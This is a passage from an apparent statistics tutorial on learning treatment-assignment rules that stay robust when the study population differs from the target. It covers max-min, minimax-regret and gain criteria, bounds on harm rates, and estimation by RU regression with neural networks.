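These thresholds come from the same outcome distributions as τ and change with them, rather than being fixed in advance. They can also be negative, in which case a robust rule can treat people whom the naive rule would leave untreated.

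### When a robust rule departs from the naive rule

Suppose everyone in some group scores 0.45 with a drug, while without it half score 0.20 and half score 0.80. The drug lowers the mean from 0.50 to 0.45, so the naive rule withholds it. At Γ = 2, however, the mean without the drug could be as low as 0.35, while the mean with it is 0.45 whatever the selection. The max-min rule therefore gives the drug, which protects against the possibility that the target population has many people who do badly untreated.

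Robustness does not always mean less treatment in applied work either. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive rules for worst-case welfare and worst-case improvement when unmeasured bias affects who got the treatment. In data from an American job-training programme, a standard rule treated nearly everyone, and the robust rules became more selective as the allowed bias grew. In data from Head Start, a preschool programme, the standard rule enrolled no children, while the robust rule gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less schooling.

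For yes-or-no outcomes, max-min and minimax regret always choose the same treatment as the naive rule. Both bounds on an arm's success rate rise with its success rate in the study, so the arm that did better in the study has the higher lower bound and the higher midpoint at every Γ. Only the gain rules can choose differently. If a max-min rule estimated from yes-or-no data moves away from the naive rule as Γ rises, as it did in the voting experiment by Lei and colleagues, the difference must come from the estimation, not the criterion.

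With continuous outcomes, minimax regret depends on skewness. Let ℓ and u be the lower and upper tail means for one arm. Adding the two bounds from the previous section gives

(lower bound + upper bound)/2 = m + (1 − 1/Γ) s, where s = (ℓ + u)/2 − m.

The term s measures how lopsided the outcomes are. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive if a few people do exceptionally well and negative if a few do exceptionally badly. The rule treats if

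τ + (1 − 1/Γ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ 0.

If outcomes are symmetric in both arms, the second term is zero and the minimax-regret rule is the naive rule at any Γ. The same is true if the treatment shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, because the two arms are then equally skewed. For a bell-shaped symptom score, the naive rule therefore has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule that does not randomise, and the analyst doesn't need to choose Γ to find it.

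Skewed outcomes can reverse the decision. In a hypothetical trial, 90 percent of participants score 0.60 on a drug and 10 percent have a reaction and score 0, while everyone scores 0.52 without it. The drug's mean is 0.54, so the naive rule recommends it. At Γ = 3, reactions could affect anywhere from 3.3 to 30 percent of the target population. The drug's average effect then lies between −0.10 and +0.06, so minimax regret withholds it. The decisions would be reversed for a drug that is slightly worse than nothing for most people but helps a few enormously.

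### Treating a fraction of the group

Minimax regret can do better if the decision-maker is willing to treat some people in a group and not others. Let p be the share treated, or each person's probability of treatment. If the effect is at its highest value, U, the people left out lose it, and regret is (1 − p)U. If the effect is at its lowest, L, the people treated bear it, and regret is p(−L). The first expression falls as p rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

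p = U/(U − L).

The worst regret at that point is −LU/(U − L). Cui derives this rule for the probability of treatment, and Manski gives an equivalent formula for the fraction of a population to treat. In the trial, p is 0.206/0.249 = 0.83.

Randomising reduces the worst regret only modestly here. Among 1,000 people, treating everyone could produce up to 43 fewer successes than the best decision, and treating nobody could produce up to 206 fewer. Treating 826 of them, chosen at random, lowers the worst regret to about 36 successes. Randomising helps most when L and U are equally far from zero, where it halves the worst regret, and hardly at all when their distances from zero are very unequal.

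When the rule may randomise, Γ matters even for symmetric outcomes. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed in both arms and the study effect is 0.3 standard deviations. The randomised rule treats everyone at Γ = 1.2, 73 percent at Γ = 1.5 and 64 percent at Γ = 2. As the bounds widen, the share treated approaches one half.

Under the other two criteria, there is no reason to split a group. The guaranteed mean from treating a share p is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀, which is a straight line in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The guaranteed gain over treating everyone or no one is also a straight line in p.

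Manski argues for splitting people between treatments as a form of diversification. If everyone gets the same treatment, only one kind of error is possible, but it can affect everyone. A split guarantees that some people get the worse treatment, but it limits the loss from either error. The objection is that people with identical records are treated differently by chance, which a clinic may find impossible to defend to a patient. The objection is weaker for an agency with more applicants than places, which may already run a lottery. Lei and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only rules that do not randomise, but this makes the worst-case regret larger.

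### Is max-min too pessimistic?

The usual complaint about max-min goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who called it ultra-pessimistic in 1951. If every rule does badly in some target populations, max-min ranks the rules by their results in those populations, however well one of the rules might do elsewhere.

Among the clinic's younger patients, for example, everyone scores 0.40 without the drug. At Γ = 2, their mean score with the drug could be anywhere from 0.35, if 30 percent have help at home, to 0.60, if 80 percent do. Max-min withholds the drug, giving up a possible gain of 0.20 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. If the untreated score were 0.36, max-min would still withhold the drug, giving up a possible gain of 0.24 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

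When both arms can be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically satisfies the max-min criterion (*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, 2023), so the criterion no longer ranks them.

One reply is that Γ already limits the pessimism. The worst case at Γ = 1.2 is a moderately unfavorable target population, and an analyst who finds the worst case absurd has probably set Γ too high. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reports a related complaint that worst cases in minimax analysis are often implausible distributions. This complaint applies to all three criteria. As one remedy, he suggests recomputing the worst case from the distributions that remain possible after the data are observed.

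The other reply is that some people are responsible for keeping outcomes above a minimum. Lei and colleagues accept max-min as a reasonable choice for a decision-maker who wants protection from the worst scenarios. One example would be a hospital that must keep average recovery above a set level. Hruza and colleagues recommend the criterion where safety comes first and connect it with the principle of doing no harm. That connection is loose, because max-min guarantees a level of success but allows harm relative to no treatment. At Γ = 1.2, for example, it treats the trial's group even though treatment could lower the success rate by 0.043.

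### Does a gain rule deserve its baseline?

The gain rule guarantees no harm relative to current practice, since it can always keep the baseline, which has zero gain. It also has a simple form under other kinds of bias. *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) derives a rule with the same structure for observational data, which follows the sign of the effect where the bounds determine it and the baseline everywhere else.

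Kallus and Zhou consider it unacceptable to replace the standard of care with a rule that might expose patients to more harm or toxicity. This baseline can vary across patients, as with clinical guidelines that already recommend treatment for some groups and not others.

But a gain rule protects the baseline regardless of its merit. Two agencies could have the same trial results, the same Γ of 1.2 and the same kind of applicants, yet one would keep the programme it already runs while the other would never start it. At least one of these decisions is wrong unless the effect is zero. Manski similarly criticises the use of hypothesis tests to choose treatments. By convention, researchers allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting an innovation and a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting one. He sees no reason why a clinician concerned with patients' welfare should prefer wrongly rejecting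 an innovation to wrongly adopting one.

Kallus and Zhou use hormone replacement therapy as a warning against acting on biased data, but the example also shows a risk of using current practice as the baseline. Observational studies had suggested that the therapy protected women from coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it after menopause for prevention. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, coronary heart disease was 40 to 50 percent less common among users. The programme's randomised trial had to stop its hormone arm early because coronary disease had risen dangerously, and prescriptions then fell by 80 percent. Preventive prescribing had become common practice before then, so a gain rule with that practice as its baseline would have kept it until the bounds proved harm.

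The best defence of a gain rule is that evidence from outside the study can support the baseline. A treatment may have decades of use and several earlier trials behind it, and the bounds from one new trial leave that evidence out. The gain rule therefore suits a hospital or regulator that must justify every departure from an established standard, provided somebody has checked that the standard has such support and is not just an unproven habit. Cui uses the term "healthcare decision-making" for the conservative form of the rule, which takes the standard of care as the baseline, and notes that most applied researchers who see bounds on either side of zero would stay with the standard and wait for better studies.

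Using the naive rule as the baseline achieves nothing under Γ-biased sampling, because no rule can guarantee a gain over it. The robustness set always includes a target population whose outcomes match the study's within every covariate group, and no rule beats the naive rule in that population. Bounds from another source can improve on such a baseline. Cui used a standard regression as the baseline for deciding which of 3,010 young men should go to college to raise their earnings, and computed bounds on the effect of attending based on whether each man had grown up near a college. The bounds reversed the baseline decision for 53 of the men.

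### Is regret the right measure?

Minimax regret needs no baseline and weighs the two possible mistakes only by their size. Cui, and Hruza and colleagues, associate it with the "opportunist", who wants protection from large errors in either direction. It suits a public agency choosing between two options when neither is an obvious default. Manski recommends it for similar reasons, as a way to act when several truths are possible and we don't know which one holds.

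Regret is an odd quantity because it compares a rule with a best rule that nobody could have known. Opocher interprets it as money. If the policymaker had to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment by the size of the effect they lost, worst-case regret would be the most the policymaker could owe. He concedes that it may never be possible to calculate the actual amount, since the mistakes often cannot be identified.

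A rule with a small worst-case regret can still do harm. Without randomising, the minimax-regret rule treats the clinic's younger patients, because a possible gain of 0.20 outweighs a possible loss of 0.05. Treatment leaves younger patients 0.05 worse off at the actual clinic and 0.10 better off at the neighbouring clinic. A decision-maker who could not accept such a loss should not use this criterion.

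The choice between two options can also depend on a third option that is not chosen. Suppose the younger patients could also receive an experimental therapy with a mean score anywhere between 0.05 and 0.90. By the formula of Hruza and colleagues, the worst-case loss is now 0.55 for the drug, 0.55 for the therapy and 0.50 for no treatment. Adding the therapy therefore changes the decision from the drug to no treatment. It would not change the max-min ranking of the drug and no treatment, because each option's lower bound does not depend on the other options. This problem can arise only with more than two options, in which case the analyst should list only those that the decision-maker would seriously consider.

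Wide bounds can also make minimax regret choose the wrong treatment where a simpler analysis would choose correctly. Cui constructs an example with two equally large groups, in both of which treatment raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and no unmeasured factor confounds the comparison. Suppose an analyst worries about such factors anyway and bounds the effect in each group using an instrumental variable (something that affects who gets treated but has no other effect on the outcome). Both intervals include zero, and minimax regret wrongly withholds treatment from one group. Applied to the bounds for the two groups combined, it correctly treats everyone.

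Savage introduced minimax regret but later lost faith in all minimax rules, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) he counted them among the "ill-founded" devices of conventional statistics. By then he held that people should assign personal probabilities to whatever they do not know. Here that would mean assigning probabilities to the possible target populations and choosing the rule with the highest expected outcome. Manski accepts this when the decision-maker finds such probabilities credible, and offers max-min and minimax regret to those who do not. Using personal probabilities sometimes leads to the same decision as minimax regret. Someone whose expected mean for each arm is the midpoint of its interval expects an effect of (L + U)/2, and so treats exactly when the minimax regret rule without randomising does.

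Someone other than the analyst can choose the criterion. Cui suggests asking the people affected about their attitude to risk and choosing each person's criterion accordingly. A patient who dreads the side effects and a patient who would try anything could then get different advice from the same bounds. When the bounds are too wide to guide compulsory assignment, Jin and colleagues also consider letting people choose for themselves, since applicants may know whether they have help at home even if nobody recorded it.

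## Checking that the guarantee can be computed from the study data

The lowest possible effect of a treatment combines the worst case for the treated arm with the best case for the untreated arm. If no single target population could contain both, the resulting guarantee would be weaker than it needs to be. Whether one population can contain both depends on how Y(0) and Y(1) are related within the same person, which cannot be learned from any trial.

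### Two unknowns, one robustness set

In the trial with yes-or-no outcomes, 38 percent of participants succeeded with treatment and 30 percent without it. Every participant belongs to one of four types. Given the share h whom the treatment harms, the two success rates determine the shares of the other three types.

| Type | Without treatment | With treatment | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
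| Harmed | Success | Failure | h |
| Helped | Failure | Success | 0.08 + h |
| Succeeds either way | Success | Success | 0.30 − h |
| Fails either way | Failure | Failure | 0.62 − h |

Any h from 0 to 0.30 fits the trial data equally well, however large the trial.

Lei and colleagues therefore build the robustness set in two steps. They first collect every study population P that agrees with the trial, meaning that within each covariate group its Y(1) has the distribution seen in the treated arm and its Y(0) has the distribution seen in the control arm. They call this collection T(P_obs), where P_obs is the distribution of the observed data. Here it contains one population for each h. For each P, they then collect every target population that has the covariate distribution Q_X and could have generated P within the limit Γ. They call this second collection R^Γ(P, Q_X). The robustness set contains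 everything reached in this way:

S^Γ = {Q : Q is in R^Γ(P, Q_X) for some P in T(P_obs)}.

At Γ = 1, the value of h makes no difference to the mean outcome of any rule. With a larger Γ, it does. The average effect in a target population is the share helped minus the share harmed. At Γ = 1.2, it is lowest when the helped get weight 1/1.2 and the harmed get weight 1.2, which gives

(0.08 + h)/1.2 − 1.2h.

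This is 0.067 if the treatment harms nobody, 0.030 if it harms 10 percent of participants and −0.043 if it harms 30 percent. It becomes negative once h exceeds about 0.18. An agency that knew h was below 0.18 could open the programme with a guaranteed gain. The trial doesn't establish this, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst h as well as the worst selection.

### Pairing the two arms

When each arm is considered separately at Γ = 1.2, the lowest possible treated success rate is 0.317 and the highest possible untreated success rate is 0.36. The first requires everyone with Y(1) = 1 to have weight 1/1.2, and the second requires everyone with Y(0) = 1 to have weight 1.2. Anyone who succeeds with or without treatment would need both weights, so the two extremes can occur together only if there are no such people, which means h = 0.30.

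In the worst case, 45 percent of participants get the high weight. This group must include everyone with Y(0) = 1, who make up 30 percent of participants, and only people with Y(1) = 0, who make up 62 percent. With h = 0.30, everyone with Y(0) = 1 also has Y(1) = 0, so the analyst can fill the remaining 15 percent with people who fail either way.

| Type | Share in the study | Weight | Share in the target |
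|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 0.300 | 1.2 | 0.360 |
| Fails either way, high weight | 0.155 | 1.2 | 0.185 |
| Fails either way, low weight | 0.165 | 0.833 | 0.138 |
| Helped | 0.380 | 0.833 | 0.317 |

The target shares add up to 1. In this population, 36 percent succeed without treatment and 31.7 percent succeed with it. A single selection pattern therefore produces both extremes, so the effect of −0.043 is possible.

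Lei and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 7. Suppose an analyst ignores the pairing, reweights the outcomes in each arm separately by factors between 1/Γ and Γ, and finds the rule with the best worst case. By the theorem, this rule is also optimal over the full robustness set.

Half of the proof is easy. Searching the arms separately covers every target population in the robustness set, because each of these populations reweights both arms by factors within the limit. However, the search might also include populations that violate the limit. For example, a target population might have success rates of 0.36 and 0.317 and contain nobody whom the treatment helps. Each arm satisfies the limit on its own. But treatment raised the trial's success rate by eight percentage points, so it must have helped at least 8 percent of participants, and under any finite Γ, every type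 of person found in the study must also appear in the target.

Such forbidden populations do no damage, because a permitted population always has the same worst-case outcomes in both arms. Lei and colleagues construct it within each covariate group:

1. In the treated arm, mark the 1/(Γ + 1) share of outcomes that get weight Γ in the worst case. For a gain over no treatment, these are the lowest outcomes.
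2. In the control arm, mark the same share. For a gain over no treatment, these are the highest outcomes.
3. Pair marked outcomes with marked outcomes, and unmarked with unmarked.
4. Give weight Γ to the marked pairs and 1/Γ to the rest.

Both arms have the same Γ, so the marked shares are equal and every outcome can be paired with one from the other arm. Pairing doesn't change the distribution of outcomes observed in each arm of the trial. Each person then has one weight, which is the worst-case weight for both of that person's outcomes.

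The worst pairing of treated and untreated outcomes depends on the objective. For a gain over no treatment, it matches low treated outcomes with high untreated ones. If a max-min rule treats part of a group at random, the worst pairing matches low treated outcomes with low untreated ones, because the rule's performance then depends on both. If a max-min rule treats everyone in a group or no one, the pairing doesn't matter, because only one outcome per person counts.

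The theorem assumes continuous outcomes, so it does not cover the voting experiment of Lei and colleagues, in which people either voted or did not. The construction still works if the analyst breaks ties at random, as the table above does by splitting the people who fail either way into two parts. As with the bounds on a single arm, these people can all get their average weight instead, here 1.01, without changing either success rate. At Γ = 3 the marked share falls to 25 percent, which is less than the 30 percent who are harmed, so the harmed are split instead, and their average weight is 2.56. The bounds for yes-or-no outcomes are therefore as sharp as those for continuous ones.

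### When the study data are not enough

**Randomisation with known probabilities.** The treated arm must represent Y(1) for all participants, and the control arm must represent Y(0). Suppose staff in the depression trial had steered younger patients with help at home towards the drug, so that 80 percent of treated younger patients had help, compared with 60 percent of all younger participants. The treated patients' mean score would be 0.60, and at Γ = 2 the analyst would report a lower bound of 0.50, even though the clinic's younger patients average only 0.35 on the drug. Γ does not cover this bias, so the analyst would also need a limit on it, such as Tan's Λ. Patients who leave the trial before their outcome is measured can cause the same problem.

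The analyst also needs to know the probability of treatment, e. To estimate an effect from individual records, Lei and colleagues count a treated person's outcome as Y/e and an untreated person's as −Y/(1 − e). In the voting experiment, researchers assigned five ninths of people to the control group and one ninth to each of four mailings, so e is 1/6 in a comparison of one mailing with the control group. A treated success then counts as 6 and an untreated success as −1.2. With success rates of 38 percent among treated people and 30 percent among untreated people, the average would be the correct effect of 0.08. An analyst who assumed e was 1/2 would get −0.37.

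Observational data can also work if the measured covariates account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated people. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, notes that the only technical difference from a randomized experiment is then whether the analyst knows the treatment probabilities exactly.

**No interference between people.** One person's outcome must not depend on who else gets the treatment. Suppose a trial trains 100 of a town's 1,000 job seekers, and 38 of them find work, as do 270 of the other 900. If the town has only those 308 vacancies, at most 30.8 percent of job seekers can find work even if everyone is trained. That is below the 31.7 percent supposedly guaranteed at Γ = 1.2, and no better than the town's overall rate during the trial. Reweighting cannot account for this, because it changes how common each kind of person is but keeps everyone's potential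 outcomes fixed.

Interference can also distort the trial itself. The mailing that Lei and colleagues analyse listed the voting records of the recipient's household and neighbours. If a neighbour in the control group heard about the letter and voted because of it, the control group's turnout would overstate turnout without any mailing.

**Target covariates within the study's range.** As with covariate weighting, the study must include every kind of person in the target population. If a trial enrolled nobody over 80, a fitted regression will still return a prediction for an 85-year-old, but that prediction is an extrapolation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* that methods relying on outcome regressions often perform poorly when covariates differ greatly between the two populations. A larger Γ does not help, because it only widens the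 bounds for groups the study observed. Treatment decisions for patients over 80 have to be based on other evidence.

The model also requires the target population to include every type of person in the study. A trial that enrolled teenagers could not have drawn all its participants from a clinic that sees only adults, so the clinic's patient population falls outside the robustness set at every Γ. The analyst can solve this by removing the teenagers from the data before learning the rule.

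Theorem 7 requires the objective to have the same mean in the study population under every pairing of Y(1) with Y(0) that fits the trial data. Any objective that adds a term for Y(1) to a term for Y(0) meets this requirement, including a rule's mean outcome and its gain over a baseline. The analyst can also subtract the cost of treatment or count a side effect recorded among treated participants.

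### Counting the people a treatment harms

A doctor who promises to do no harm may want to limit the share of patients whom a treatment makes worse off, which Kallus calls the fraction negatively affected. In the trial this fraction is h, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30 even at Γ = 1, when the target population has the same outcomes as the study. Kallus proves that data identify this fraction only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same covariates would have the same outcome without treatment.

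For a switch from treating no one to treating everyone, let μ₀ and μ₁ be the success rates without and with treatment in one covariate group. The share harmed in that group lies between

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) and min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁),

and these bounds are sharp. The lower bound holds because a fall in the success rate needs at least that many people to lose. The upper bound holds because a harmed person must succeed without treatment and fail with it, so the harmed cannot outnumber either group.

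Covariates can narrow the range. Suppose half of the trial's participants are under 50, and treatment raises their success rate from 50 to 70 percent but lowers the older half's rate from 10 to 6 percent. The overall success rates are still 30 percent without treatment and 38 percent with it. The treatment harms between 0 and 30 percent of the younger participants and between 4 and 10 percent of the older ones, so it harms between 2 and 20 percent overall. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) develops such bounds by dividing participants by their covariates.

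A rule with a guaranteed average gain can still harm many people. Without covariates, the lowest possible average effect at Γ = 1.1 is about +0.015, so the gain rule would treat everyone. In that worst case, the treatment helps 34.5 percent of the target population and harms 33 percent. The guarantee covers only the average outcome, but someone who hears "no worse than current practice" could easily take it as a promise about individuals.

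Other objectives have the same problem. The share of people who benefit is 0.08 + h, which could be anything from 0.08 to 0.38. The average effect among the worst-affected tenth of participants could be 0 if the treatment harms nobody, or −1 if it harms everyone in that tenth.

A decision-maker who cares about individual harm can limit the upper bound on the harm rate. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) proposes several ways to learn rules that limit the harm rate when the data only bound it. These methods assume that measured covariates account for who got the treatment, and selection into the study needs a further allowance. At Γ = 1.2, for example, the highest possible harm rate in the trial without covariates rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

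Researchers can also choose a harm that they can record under one treatment. For example, a trial can show how many treated patients had severe nausea, but not how many of them would have been well without the drug. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) distinguishes the fraction negatively affected from the expected level of an adverse health outcome, and develops guarantees on treatment risk that allow for selection bias. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) instead separates harm that a treatment causes directly from harm that it causes through an intermediate variable, which requires still more knowledge about how outcomes are related.

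### When the target's covariates matter

The robustness set includes the target's covariate distribution, Q_X, but a rule that can treat each covariate group separately does not depend on Q_X. As with the naive rule, each group adds its own term, in this case to the rule's worst-case value. The group's share of the target population only multiplies that term, so the best decision for a group is the same whether it makes up 1 percent of the target or 90 percent.

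The trial with two age groups shows this at Γ = 1.2.

| Age group | Lowest success rate if treated | Lowest success rate if untreated | Max-min decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.640 | 0.417 | Treat |
| 50 and over | 0.050 | 0.083 | Withhold |

The guaranteed mean outcome depends on the mix of ages in the target population, even though the rule itself does not. The guaranteed success rate is 0.53 if 80 percent of the target population are under 50, but only 0.19 if 20 percent are. An analyst can therefore learn an unrestricted rule before anyone has described the target population, but cannot say how well the rule will do there.

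This independence no longer holds when the rule has to make one decision for groups that need different ones. A single age cut-off is both the simplest linear rule and the shallowest possible tree. Suppose the lowest possible effect is +0.10 for people under 40, −0.10 for those between 40 and 65, and +0.10 for those over 65. An unrestricted rule treats the youngest and oldest groups. A rule with one cut-off has to leave one of those groups untreated or treat the middle group as well.

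| Population | Share under 40 | Share 40 to 65 | Share over 65 | Gain from treating under 40 | Gain from treating over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Target | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Treating everyone would gain 0.04 in either population. The best cut-off rule in the study treats people under 40, while the best one in the target treats people over 65. The same conflict can arise if the rule is not allowed to use a recorded covariate such as sex, because it must then treat men and women alike.

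The loss from using the study's best rule in the target population can be large. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, simulate a study and a target population that have the same conditional treatment effects but different averages of two covariates. A curve separates those who benefit from those who don't, and the rule has to approximate it with a straight line. They score each rule by its mean advantage over making the opposite decision for everyone. In the target population, the best line from the study scores 0.29 and the best line for the target scores 5.31, so using the study's line loses 94 percent of the achievable score. A rule that followed the curve would have been optimal in both populations.

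Budgets have a similar effect. *Who Should Be Treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) considers rules with a limit on spending or capacity. Suppose a programme has places for half of the population, and its guaranteed gain is 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B. In the study, A makes up 20 percent of participants and B 30 percent, so the programme can treat both. If each group makes up half of the target population, A fills every place and B gets none, even though B's response to treatment is the same as in the study.

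The pairing argument still holds for restricted rules, since an analyst can construct the worst case for any rule one covariate group at a time. But the analyst must now combine these worst cases in the proportions of the target population, which requires covariate weights. Sahoo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for predictions and include the weights in their RU regression. They observe that this requires knowing the target's covariate distribution, a limitation of any method that restricts only how outcomes differ among people with the same covariates.

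The analyst can calculate the weights without outcomes from the target population. Liu and colleagues combine the study's records with covariate records from the target and estimate s(x), the probability that a record with covariates x comes from the study. The weight is proportional to (1 − s(x))/s(x). If the analyst combines 1,000 records from the depression trial with 1,000 from the clinic, s is 2/3 for people under 50 and 1/4 for older people. The weights are then 0.5 and 3, the same as those from the ratio of shares.

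*Robust Sample Weighting to Facilitate Individualized Treatment Rule Learning* (2021) proposes weights that correct for covariate differences between the study and the target, and between treated and untreated participants. If the target's covariate distribution is unknown, the analyst can look for a restricted rule that performs well across a range of covariate distributions. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) does this for welfare programmes that agencies design in some counties and use in others. Its method assumes conditional effects stay the same, so it does not protect against the unmeasured selection that Γ describes.

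### A checklist before estimation

1. Take the treatment probabilities from the trial protocol, and find out whether staff departed from them. Count the participants with missing outcomes in each arm.
2. Ask whether the treatment would work as well if everyone eligible received it. Look for shared resources, such as jobs or hospital beds, and for ways in which treated people could affect untreated ones.
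3. Compare the covariates of the two populations. Remove study participants of a kind that the target does not contain, and do not apply the rule to people of a kind that the study did not enrol.
4. Write the objective as a term for Y(1) plus a term for Y(0). If that is impossible, bound the objective over all possible pairings, and do not rely on Theorem 7.
5. If individual harm matters, report the highest possible share harmed alongside the guaranteed mean or gain.
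6. List every restriction on the rule, including its shape, its budget and any covariates that it may not use. If there are any, obtain the target's covariates and calculate weights.
7. For an unrestricted rule, obtain the target's covariates anyway if someone wants to know what mean outcome it guarantees.

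## Estimating the rule

The formulas so far require the analyst to know the distribution of outcomes in each arm for each covariate group. A trial provides only a sample, often with so many covariates that few participants share the same values. The analyst can estimate the bounds and insert them into the formulas, minimise a single loss that includes the worst case, or give every participant a score and search for the rule with the highest average score.

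### Plug-in estimation

The plug-in procedure follows the formulas step by step:

1. In each arm, regress the outcome on the covariates. The prediction at x is the arm's estimated mean, m(x).
2. In each arm, use quantile regression to estimate the cut-off q(x) that has a share 1/(Γ + 1) of outcomes below it. An upper bound needs the cut-off with that share above it.
3. Estimate the tail mean, which is the average outcome beyond the cut-off.
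4. Combine the two means. With ℓ(x) for the lower tail mean, the lower bound is m(x)/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)ℓ(x). The upper bound uses the upper tail mean in the same way.
5. Compare the bounds as the chosen criterion requires.

Max-min requires six fitted functions (a mean, a cut-off and a tail mean for each arm). Minimax regret requires ten, because it uses both tails in each arm, and each tail has its own cut-off and tail mean.

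Most of the error comes from the tails. In a trial with 2,000 participants in 20 equally large covariate groups, with half of each group treated, each group has 50 treated members. The tail mean is estimated from about 17 of them at Γ = 2 and from ten at Γ = 4. As Γ grows to allow for more bias, the formula also gives this least reliable estimate more weight, from one half at Γ = 2 to three quarters at Γ = 4.

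An error in the cut-off carries over into the tail mean. For example, if outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Γ = 2, the correct cut-off is 0.333, the lowest third averages 0.167, and the lower bound is 0.333. An analyst who puts the cut-off at 0.40 and averages everything below it gets a tail mean of 0.20 and a bound of 0.35, which is too high. If the tail mean and the arm mean are fitted separately, the estimated tail mean can also exceed the estimated arm mean, and then the "lower" bound does too.

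The final comparison is less sensitive to errors. An error changes the decision only if it is larger than the gap between the two quantities being compared, and under max-min a wrong decision lowers the worst-case value by at most that gap.

Lei and colleagues warn that the plug-in approach may be burdensome and perform poorly. They don't measure how poorly it performs, because their simulations compare their own method with rules computed from the true distributions. Jin and colleagues warn more specifically that, in the related problem of confounded data, simple plug-in estimates of worst-case welfare can be severely biased if the estimated cut-offs or treatment probabilities are inaccurate.

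Neither warning has much force for yes-or-no outcomes. There, the success rate m determines everything else:

lower bound = the larger of m/Γ and 1 − Γ(1 − m),

upper bound = the smaller of Γm and 1 − (1 − m)/Γ.

The analyst fits one regression per arm and needs no quantiles.

### One loss with the worst case inside

RU regression avoids the separate fits. Sahoo, Lei and Wager named it after R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev because its central step comes from their 2000 work on financial risk.

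It is easiest to start with losses. With T for the mean of the highest 1/(Γ + 1) share of losses, the earlier formula for the worst-case mean becomes

E[loss]/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)T.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that a tail mean is the solution to a minimisation over an auxiliary number a:

T = min over a of { a + (Γ + 1) E[(loss − a)₊] },

where (loss − a)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a, or zero if it does not. To see why, raise a slightly. The first term rises by the same amount. The second falls by that amount times Γ + 1 times the share of losses above a. The two changes cancel when the share is exactly 1/(Γ + 1), so the best a is the cut-off for the tail. At that point, the expression adds the tail's average excess over the cut-off to the cut-off itself, which gives the tail mean.

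Now put this expression for T into the worst-case mean. Since (1 − 1/Γ)(Γ + 1) = Γ − 1/Γ, each participant contributes

RU loss = loss/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)a + (Γ − 1/Γ)(loss − a)₊.

The coefficient is 1/Γ for a loss below a and 1/Γ + (Γ − 1/Γ) = Γ for a loss above a. These are the weights of the worst target population, so the analyst never has to construct it.

The trial with a 38 percent success rate under treatment provides a check, with failure counted as a loss of 1, success as 0, and Γ = 1.2. The average RU loss is 0.744 at a = 0, 0.714 at a = 0.5, and 0.683 at a = 1, and it rises beyond a = 1. The minimum of 0.683 corresponds to a success rate of 0.317, which matches the lower bound from the earlier formula.

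The correct value of a minimises the average, so a wrong value can only raise it. In the example with evenly spread outcomes, let the loss be 1 minus the outcome. A cut-off at an outcome of 0.40 then means a = 0.60, and the RU formula gives a lower bound of 0.330, which is 0.003 below the correct value of 0.333. The same mistake made the plug-in bound 0.017 too high.

The original problem minimises over rules but maximises over target populations. The new problem minimises in both steps, so software can solve for the rule and *a* together.

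For a treatment rule, let p(x) be the probability with which the rule treats someone with covariates x, let W be 1 for treated participants and 0 for the rest, and let e be the trial's treatment probability. A participant's value is

p(x)WY/e + (1 − p(x))(1 − W)Y/(1 − e),

and the loss is minus this value. Within a covariate group, minimising the RU loss over a leaves −[pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀], which is lowest under the max-min rule.

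### Why a depends on covariates and treatment arm

The limit Γ applies within each covariate group, and each group has its own cut-off, so the auxiliary number has to be a function a(x). Sahoo and colleagues prove that using a single number would solve a different problem, in which Γ limits selection on measured and unmeasured attributes together.

In their example, outcomes are 10 or −10 in one group and 4 or −4 in the other, and two thirds of people in each group have the positive outcome. The ordinary predictions are 3.33 and 1.33. At Γ = 1.5, the negative outcomes could make up half of either group, and the robust predictions with a separate cut-off for each group are both 0. With one shared cut-off, the prediction for the first group falls to 1.00, while the prediction for the second stays at 1.33. This reverses the order of the groups, although their outcomes differ only in scale. The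 second group gets no protection because its errors are too small to reach the tail beyond the shared cut-off.

In a treatment problem, the cut-off must also depend on the arm. Suppose everyone scores 0.40 on the drug, the trial treats half of its participants, and the rule treats everyone. Each treated participant has a value of 0.40/0.5 = 0.80, and each untreated participant has a value of 0. The worst-case mean should be 0.40, because reweighting identical scores does not change their mean. But with a common cut-off at Γ = 2, the lowest third of values is all zeros from the untreated arm. The treated arm gets half its normal weight, and the estimated worst case drops to 0.20. This calculation treats random assignment to the drug as a trait of the people in the target population. Using a separate cut-off for each arm, a(x, w), applies the bias limit only to outcomes.

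### Training the two networks

Lei and colleagues use one neural network for the rule and another for a. The first takes the covariates and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the rule assigns treatment if this number is at least one half. The second takes the covariates and the treatment arm. In each training step, the software computes the three terms of the RU loss for a batch of participants and adjusts both networks to reduce the sum of these terms. The networks don't have to be large. Each of theirs has three hidden layers of 64 units, and together they have about 17,000 parameters.

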